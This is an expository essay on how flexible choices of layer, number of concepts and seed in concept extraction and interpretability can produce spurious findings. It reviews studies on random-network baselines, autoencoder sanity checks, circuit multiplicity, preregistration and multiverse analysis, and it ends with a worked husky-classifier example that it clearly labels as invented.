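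Four layers, six values of k, three recursion depths and five seeds give 360 configurations. Suppose each has a 1% chance of producing a convincing but spurious result, such as a concept that people can name but that reflects an accident of the sample. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one configuration produces such a result is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%.

In practice the configurations share a network and usually the same images, so their results are correlated. If the 360 configurations are worth only 30 independent tries, the probability falls to 26%. The 1% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

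| Independent tries | 1% chance per try | 5% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 360 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The number of independent tries also depends on the method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 dictionary entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds, so each new seed gives the analyst many new concepts to choose from. The seed mattered far less in the much smaller GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared.

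Choosing the configuration with the highest score also inflates that score, even when none of the concepts are spurious. Suppose 30 configurations are equally good, and people can identify the concepts from each one 70% of the time. If each configuration is tested separately and its measured score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest of the 30 scores will be about 80% on average. Reporting that score would overstate how recognisable the concepts are by about 10 points on average.

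### Undisclosed flexibility and forking paths

Psychologists had this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data produces false findings. In one real experiment, they found that students who had listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had heard another song. They got this statistically significant result (p = 0.04) using only common research practices.

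They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often a researcher could still find one at the usual 5% threshold:

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or average them | 9.5% |
| Add ten participants per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions or not | 12.6% |
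| All of these | 60.7% |

The combined rate is higher than the sum of the four separate rates, which is 41.5%. This is possible because the researcher can combine every choice with every other, just as the analyst can combine layers with values of k. According to Simmons and colleagues, researchers want a clear result and, when the right choice is ambiguous, easily convince themselves without malice that the one that gives a clear result is correct.

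An analyst can have the same problem after running a single configuration. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a subtler case where she runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. For example, an analyst might suspect that a classifier relies on backgrounds. Her first extraction returns a "snow" concept, so she reports it. If it had returned a blend of snow and fur, she would have split the blend, and if it had returned only fur, she would have tried an earlier layer. She ran only one extraction, but several different outcomes would have led her to the same conclusion.

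An analyst's expectations can influence the choice of layer, number of concepts and granularity. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of one dataset on immigration and support for welfare without making major methodological errors. Agents with opposing personas tended to choose different settings. Similarly, an analyst who expects to find a biased model may, without noticing, choose different settings from one who hopes the model is unbiased.

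Researchers are more tempted to try many settings when each run is quick and cheap. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that the expense of recruiting human participants discourages endless variations, while another run with an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Concept extraction is also fairly quick. Kowal and colleagues needed 15 minutes per class for four layers, and at that rate 360 runs would take less than four days on one graphics card.

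*X Hacking* (2024) uses that term for a related practice in explainable AI, where someone searches models that predict about equally well to find one with a convenient explanation. In concept extraction, the analyst keeps the model fixed and varies the explanation method.

An analyst who judges concepts by whether their image patches look convincing doesn't know how often that judgment is wrong, so she can't correct for having tried many configurations. A statistician who runs many tests can set a stricter p-value threshold because the error rate is known. TCAV's significance test helps with one concept at a time, but it doesn't account for the configurations the analyst tried before.

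### Plausible concepts from untrained networks

Adjusting settings until concepts look interpretable would do less harm if interpretable concepts appeared only in networks that had learned something. Researchers can test whether they do by running the same methods on networks with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which was given 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive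 (p < 0.05), and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment better than chance.

The paper acknowledges that correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because the activations of a random network still contain information about the words in the input. The result may be far above chance but no better than a random network can achieve. The paper therefore recommends comparing findings with those from a randomised copy of the network. This comparison can't solve another problem the paper describes, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well. Changing the settings can then move the analyst from one explanation to another, without any way to tell from the data which is right.

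Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
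- a model with random weights except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

They sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. A language model read texts that activated an entry, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other examples activated the entry. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Results on a smaller Pythia model changed little across dictionaries 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, or between 16 and 32 active entries.

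The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still receives the same vector every time the word "Paris" appears, so its activations for "Paris" have something in common. An autoencoder can learn an easily described entry for them. Fresh noise removes this regularity. Random image networks may behave similarly, since patches of the same colour are alike before the network processes them, but these experiments covered only text.

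Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many tokens activated an entry. In the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the concepts became more abstract, whereas most entries in the randomised models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score therefore did not capture a real difference in what the autoencoders had found. The score distinguished trained from randomised models better in the smallest models. They also cite an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more from trained networks than from random ones.

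Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In their strictest versions, either the dictionary vectors or the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a looser version, the dictionary vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. On Gemma 2 2B and similar models, the best of these versions nearly matched ordinary autoencoders:

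| Measure | Partly random | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known property with one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks because the looser version can still learn a lot. A vector of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. That is a large move towards a particular pattern in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors are nearly at right angles. The strict versions did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only about 60% of the variation. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even so, in one comparison a fully random dictionary detected known properties as well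 as an ordinary one, which suggests that with tens of thousands of entries, some will fit almost any property by chance.

The same team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. An analyst who chose settings because the concepts looked interpretable therefore can't rely on good reconstruction to show that those concepts are correct.

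### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

These experiments show that a plausible concept can be uninformative, but they do not measure how often changing the settings would change an analyst's conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuit discovery, a different branch of interpretability research. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections thought to carry out a particular task. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool with different defensible settings would give a regulator the same account of a model.

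The task was for GPT-2 small to identify the indirect object of a sentence. For example, it should predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and combined seven methods of finding circuits, seven ways of disabling connections, four ways of corrupting the input, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two sets of prompts and five seeds. Removing the combinations that made no sense left 18,480. Mahale preregistered the plan, fixing it with a public timestamp before the main experiment began.

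One of the seven methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the network it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was. The claims differed in 73.2% of all pairs of specifications.

The most common claim, made under 41.1% of the specifications, was that the model relied on a large circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it relied on a small circuit in the late layers. In nearly a quarter of all pairs of specifications, one led to the first claim and the other to the second, which contradicts it. The circuits differed even more than the claims, with a median overlap of 4% of their connections. The circuits also tended to get different examples right, so they were not just different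 descriptions of one mechanism.

No single setting explained the disagreement. Using the same evaluation metric reduced it most but still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Using the same seed made almost no difference, although the seed only selected the prompts and did not affect the search.

Circuit size mattered much more. Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size, and generated random circuits of the same sizes as a baseline:

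| Comparison | Discovered circuits disagree | Random circuits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, claim about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal size, discovered circuits are clearly more stable than random ones, so circuit discovery finds something real. The first row seems to show the opposite because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the network and always yields the same claim. For an analyst interested in the layers, the 27.1% is more relevant than the headline 73.2%, much of which comes from circuits of different sizes. But more than a quarter of equally defensible pairs still differ on which layers matter, so one circuit is weak evidence of which ones do.

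The sample of circuits is also uneven. Almost every circuit passed one evaluation metric, while 63–78% failed the others, so that metric accounts for just over half of the 7,561 claims instead of a quarter. A different balance would change the percentages. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

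### The missing study of concept extraction

The 73.2% figure is for circuits, so it doesn't directly measure how often two analysts would extract different concepts. No comparable study of concept extraction seems to exist. The ConSim evaluation comes closest, but Poché and colleagues varied k to compare extraction methods fairly. They didn't count how often a different k would change what someone concluded about a classifier.

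More often, researchers vary one setting and hold the others fixed. *CENDRe* (2026), which presents a concept extraction method, varies the number of small clusters the method forms before merging them into concepts. On one artificial dataset, the version that merges them by density broke down when the method formed more than a few hundred clusters, while the version that uses the silhouette score was much less sensitive to the number. But changing one setting at a time tests few of the possible combinations, so an analyst would not find out whether a k that works at one layer fails at another. In the example with 360 configurations, it would test only one starting configuration and 14 variations.

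*Cluster Paths* (2025) takes more care in setting up CRAFT as a rival method. It tries several values of k and several patch sizes, and scores each combination on how well the concepts match across two seeds, how far importance is concentrated in a few concepts, and how much the concepts overlap. None of these scores depends on whether a person can name the concepts. They still involve judgement, such as a preference for a few dominant concepts, but they leave less room for choosing the settings whose concepts look most interpretable.

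A study like Mahale's could be done for concepts. Researchers could fix a question in advance, such as whether the most important husky concept is part of the dog or the background, and answer it under all 360 configurations. They would need an automatic rule for telling dog from background, because people labeling by hand could adjust their labels after seeing the results. No one has done this yet, so we don't know whether the disagreement is nearer 5% or 70%.

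### When choosing readable settings is legitimate

An analyst can reply that choosing settings for readability is no more dishonest than choosing the scale of a map, because she was never looking for the one true set of concepts. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a true cluster and use clustering for many purposes. If the purpose is to explain a model to doctors, ten concepts they can follow are better than fifty they can't.

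The reply also holds when the aim is to generate hypotheses. Exploratory research looks for ideas in the data, while confirmatory research tests ideas fixed beforehand. *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis* describes trying one method after another as natural in exploration, as long as researchers say that they did so and don't report only the best result. If our analyst suspects that snow matters to the husky classifier, she can paste snow behind other dogs and see whether the husky score rises. This test doesn't depend on how many configurations she tried to get the idea. But if she tests twenty such ideas, she has to account for the number of tests.

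Interactive tools are well suited to exploration. *Clustrophile 2* (2018), a tool for general data analysis, guides users through different clusterings partly so that they don't fixate on one too early. *ConceptExplainer* lets people without expertise in deep learning explore an image classifier's concepts in a similar way. They can change the layer, the settings of ACE, and the clustering method and number of clusters used to group similar concepts from different classes. The tool suggests the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, and users can hover over other numbers to see their scores.

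Ten people tried the tool in a study, and their comments show both the value and the danger of exploring this way. Some noticed tiger stripes among the concepts for "tiger cat", looked at the photographs and realised that the dataset contained tigers with the wrong label. Anyone can check that finding by looking at the pictures, whatever the settings were. Another participant said it made no sense that the most important concepts for a class were patches of background, and that "middle concepts should be moved up". But the network may have relied on the background. If so, a user who changed the layer or the number of clusters until the ranking looked sensible would have hidden what the tool is meant to reveal, and the final screen would not show that she had changed the settings.

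The defence therefore fails when the analyst uses the chosen configuration as evidence about the network. She can't conclude that a network "thinks in human concepts" if she rejected every configuration whose concepts she couldn't name. She also can't cite the importance ranking as a finding if she kept the configuration because its ranking seemed right. Even an explanation meant only for communication becomes a claim about the model once a doctor or regulator relies on it.

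Claims that something is absent are especially risky. Suppose a network that diagnoses skin conditions uses skin tone, and at k = 30 this appears as three concepts that are hard to interpret. The analyst lowers k to 10, and skin tone merges into a concept she calls "close-up photograph". All ten concepts now have clear names, and none refers to skin tone. If she reports that the network doesn't use skin tone, she is wrong, and her search for readable concepts removed the evidence that it does.

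## A selection procedure with checks and a worked example

An analyst can try many configurations without fooling herself if she decides in advance how to choose among them and sets some data aside to test what she finds.

### The steps in order

1. State the question and the claim that the concepts have to support. "What does the network see in huskies?" is too vague to test, whereas "removing a background concept changes more than 10% of the husky predictions" could turn out to be false.
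2. List the defensible configurations and write down the rule for choosing one before looking at any concepts. The rule can use stability and completeness, which a program can compute, but not the analyst's own impression of whether the concepts make sense.
3. Divide the data into a discovery part for extracting concepts, a selection part for comparing configurations and a test part. Keep all crops of one photograph in the same part, because otherwise test crops could overlap with crops that the method has already fitted.
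4. Run every configuration on the list, including any that seem unpromising.
5. Apply the rule, even if another configuration has more appealing concepts.
6. Test the claim once on the test part, and report the result whatever it is.

An analyst who doesn't yet know which settings are reasonable can run a pilot first. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used one combination of network, layer and dictionary size to design the experiment, then left it out of the main comparisons. For the other combinations, Li trained autoencoders on 4,000 photographs, fitted prediction rules on 500 others, and scored the rules on 500 more, then again on another 500. Li also marked every analysis added after seeing the main results, including the paper's most accurate prediction rule, so readers can tell which findings were planned. Mahale drafted an abstract for each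 of the two possible outcomes before the main run of the circuit study, to avoid presenting either result as a surprise.

### What each check can rule out

The analyst should also decide in advance which results would make her change the claim. For example, before comparing a trained dictionary with a random one, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) set a condition for keeping its title. The trained dictionary had to be clearly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The random dictionary did worse than even the model's plain activations in all 16.

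Running the same pipeline on a network with random weights shows which results don't require training. Many image networks rescale their activations using averages stored during training, and these averages no longer fit once the weights are random. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recomputes them for its random control. If the random network's concepts are as stable and as easy to name as the trained network's, stability and clear names are not evidence of learning. The trained network may still use the concepts, but the analyst needs other evidence to show that it does.

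The comparison also needs a score that differs clearly between the two. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen random vectors had interpretability scores close to those of trained ones, but were much worse at controlling how a model identifies indirect objects. A fully random network may be too easy to beat, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests milder alternatives, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network.

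Shuffling each column of the activation matrix independently tests whether the concepts reflect combinations of numbers or just the values in each column. For example, take two striped patches, each with activations (2, 0, 1), and two grassy ones, each with (0, 2, 1). Shuffling the first column could give (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Each column has the same values as before, but stripes and grass can now occur together. Shuffling whole rows would not change the result, because extraction ignores their order.

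*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a standard version, parallel analysis, which keeps the first component only if it is larger than a set percentage of the first components from shuffled copies. If a dictionary rebuilds shuffled activations about as well as real ones, the analyst has no evidence that its concepts are real combinations. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) warns that weak patterns are less likely to pass when a strong one is present. Shuffling keeps the variation that the strong pattern adds to each column, which raises the threshold for the other patterns.

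Retraining with new seeds shows whether a concept depends on the random initialization. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a dictionary entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable entries mostly tracked surface details such as fragments of words, and disabling them hardly affected the model's predictions.

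An entry can fail this check without being noise. The team found that the unstable entries from one run, taken together, covered much the same subspace as those from another, so each run may divide the same real pattern differently. In that case the analyst can report the subspace but not the individual entries. She should also compare seeds at a fixed dictionary size, because Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

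The analyst should have the concepts named by people who don't know which configuration produced them or what she expects. She can mix concepts from the chosen configuration with concepts from rejected ones and from the random network, and ask several people to name each. A second group uses the names to pick out new crops that show the concept. If the namers disagree, or the second group can't pick out the right crops from the names, the analyst should drop her own label, but she can still report the concept by showing its crops.

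Removing a concept tests whether the output depends on it. A strong association is a poor substitute for this test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An association-based method ranked one dictionary entry first, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the entry ranked 23rd raised the probability from 35% to 40%. The team picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their broader results support the same conclusion. Predictions based on association got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of removals, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on the model's gradients.

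The analyst should compare removing each concept with removing random directions of the same length, since any large enough change to the activations can alter the output. If the output doesn't change, the result shows only that the concept isn't necessary, because the network may not use it or another part of the network may compensate for its loss.

### Reporting all the configurations

Fixing the configuration in advance prevents the analyst from picking a convenient one, but the analyst still doesn't know whether another reasonable choice would have changed the answer. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) therefore propose running the analysis for every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results.

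They tried this on a published claim that the effect of fertility during the menstrual cycle on women's religiosity depends on whether they are single. The original analysis of the first study found a significant effect (p = 0.012). But five ways to define the fertile days, three ways to classify relationships and several other choices gave 120 consistent combinations. Only 7 produced a significant result, about as many as the 6 expected by chance at the 5% threshold.

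In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave significant results, and much depended on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. Steegen and colleagues suggest removing that choice in future by asking a clearer question. They set no threshold for calling a result robust. Their approach is useful for concept extraction because it shows which settings matter as well as how much the results vary. The analyst can then look for a better reason to choose one option, such as the proof that favours the penultimate layer when she needs exact contributions to a class score.

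A specification curve displays these results in one figure. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, list the reasonable analyses, plot their results and test them jointly. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies the method to three findings and judges one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. For concepts, the upper panel could show how many predictions change when the analyst removes the most important background concept, with runs sorted from smallest to largest effect. The lower panel could mark each run's layer, number of concepts and seed, so that readers can see whether all the small effects come from one layer.

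Researchers often measure which setting matters most by fitting a regression that predicts the result from the settings. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cautions that this can be misleading if the regression fits poorly. An analyst with a complete grid can instead fix one setting at a time and see how much disagreement remains, as Mahale did. Averages can also mislead. If half the runs attribute 40% of a score to the background and the other half attribute none, the average of 20% describes none of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) recommends checking whether any single model supports the average explanation.

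### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Sparse autoencoders add a multiple-testing problem within each configuration, because some of their many entries will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the entries' coefficients:

1. Generate a knockoff for each entry. It should have the same correlations with the other entries as the original, but the procedure generates it without using the labels.
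2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the originals and knockoffs together.
3. For each entry, let W be the size of the original's weight minus the size of the knockoff's weight. If the entry is useless, W is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. Keep the entries with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) / (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ q

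The number of strongly negative entries estimates how many useless entries passed on the positive side. Setting q = 0.1 is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar used film reviews to test which entries of an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-70M carry information about sentiment. Of the 512 most active entries, 129 passed at the threshold t = 0.158. At most 11 entries could have had W ≤ −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 10%.

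The 10% is an average over repetitions, so the share of false discoveries among these particular 129 entries could be higher. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that follow the same distribution as the originals. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, but the real coefficients are never negative and often exactly zero, so the true error rate is uncertain. Enkhbayar interprets the 75% of entries that did not pass as noise or spurious correlations, but an entry can also fail because its signal is weak or because the classifier used a similar entry instead. The experiment covered one layer and one random seed, and excluded more than 98% of the autoencoder's 32,768 entries before testing.

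Enkhbayar acknowledges that knockoffs detect associations, not causes, so the analyst still has to remove an entry to see whether the model uses it. Knockoffs also don't account for the search over configurations, so the 10% would no longer apply if she ran them on 60 dictionaries and reported only the most impressive list.

### An invented example with 60 runs

This example and its numbers are invented. An analyst wants to know whether a ResNet50 relies on the background when it predicts "husky". She collects 3,000 photographs that the network labels as huskies and uses 1,800 for discovery, 600 for selection and 600 for the test. She will run NMF on crops at stages 2, 3 and 4 of the network, with k = 5, 10, 20 and 40 and five seeds. The 60 runs will produce 1,125 concepts in total.

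Before the first run, she writes down three rules:

- A concept counts as background if at least 80 of its 100 strongest crops lie outside the dog. Annotators have already outlined the dogs.
- A combination of layer and k qualifies if its concepts preserve at least 80% of the husky predictions and at least 80% of them return with another seed. Among the combinations that qualify, she will take the smallest k, then the latest layer if there is a tie, and use the first seed.
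- She will remove the most important background concept from the test photographs. She will claim that the network relies on it if more than 10% of the predictions change, and at least three times as many as when she removes random directions of the same length.

To count how often a concept recurs, she matches concepts between runs on the same layer by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues count two entries as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, but NMF needs a stricter threshold because its vectors contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated concepts can have a high cosine. Within a single dictionary, 99% of the pairs have a cosine below 0.85, so she sets the threshold at 0.9.

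Two concepts can have similar vectors and still be active on different crops. Li measures the difference between what they add to the activations as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the vectors, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients over the same inputs, and r is the second concept's overall strength divided by the first's. Identical concepts score 0, and Li's limit for predicting that two removals will have nearly the same effect is 0.25. With c = 0.95, r = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 0.86, far above the limit. In Li's experiments, only 12–70% of matched pairs changed the network's output in nearly the same way when removed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. The analyst therefore applies this second check to any concept she plans to report.

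She can't compare vectors from different layers directly, so she runs the same 3,000 selection crops through both layers and matches two concepts if they share at least 50 of their 100 strongest crops. Two random sets of 100 would share about three crops. This method is less precise than comparing vectors, because it would also match "snow" at one layer with "sledge" at another if they always appeared together.

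Two of the concepts are "snow", which recurs in 51 runs, and "rope", which recurs in 7. Ten people who didn't know the configurations chose the names.

| Stage | k | Predictions preserved | Concepts that return | Seeds with "snow" (of 5) | Seeds with "rope" (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 31% | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 42% | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 55% | 71% | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 66% | 62% | 5 | 5 |
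| 3 | 5 | 58% | 92% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 72% | 88% | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 83% | 81% | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 89% | 64% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 78% | 94% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 88% | 86% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 93% | 73% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 96% | 55% | 4 | 0 |

Only stage 3 with 20 concepts and stage 4 with 10 qualify, so the rule selects stage 4 with 10. Its most important background concept is "snow". Removing it changes the prediction for 96 of the 600 test photographs, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13–19%. Removing random directions changes 2% of predictions on average. Both conditions hold, so the analyst can claim that the network relies on this concept when it predicts "husky". She would have to edit the photographs to show that the network responds to snow itself and not to bright areas in general.

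She can also say that finding "snow" did not depend on a lucky seed. Seven of the nine runs that didn't find it used stage 2 and only 5 or 10 concepts. But finding it in 51 of 60 runs doesn't mean there is an 85% chance that the concept is real, because the runs share one network and one set of photographs, and the percentage depends on her grid. Without stage 2, it would have been 95% (38 of 40). If she had added stage 1 and found no "snow" there, it would have been 64% (51 of 80).

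The high count also does not show that the network learned the concept. When she repeats the 60 runs on a network with random weights, "snow" appears in 43 of them, probably because the patches are all white. She therefore bases her claim on the removal test.

"Rope" is unlikely to have appeared in seven runs by accident. All seven come from stage 2, and the concept appears with every seed at k = 40. If seven appearances fell at random among the 60 runs, the chance that they would include all five seeds of any one combination is about 1 in 22,000. The random network never produces the concept. A coincidental pattern in the photographs could still recur with every seed, so the analyst extracts concepts from each half of the discovery photographs separately, and "rope" appears in both.

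Fel, Picard and colleagues point out that a concept found in only one layer can still be real, because other layers may merge it with something else. By stage 3, this network may have combined ropes with sledges. NMF may also miss such a small detail when it extracts only 5 or 10 concepts. Counting all 60 runs equally would discard these concepts. If the seven runs had been scattered over all three layers, with no combination producing "rope" more than once, she would have had little reason to take it seriously.

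She can report that NMF reliably finds a concept that people call "rope" at stage 2 when she requests 40 concepts. That combination failed her selection rule, but the rule applies to whole dictionaries and doesn't rule out individual concepts. She can't yet say that the network uses "rope" to recognise huskies. Her plan allowed one test, so she lists "rope" as a hypothesis to test by removal on new photographs.

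### What a report should disclose

- The question, the claim and the date when the analyst fixed them, along with any exploration before that date
- Every configuration she ran, including runs that failed or that she abandoned
- The selection rule and each configuration's scores
- How she divided the data, and how many times she used the test part
- The rules and thresholds for matching concepts, with counts for each layer and number of concepts as well as the total
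- The result of every control, including those that weakened the claim
- Who named the concepts and what they knew about the configurations
- Every departure from the plan, with its date and whether she had already seen the affected result
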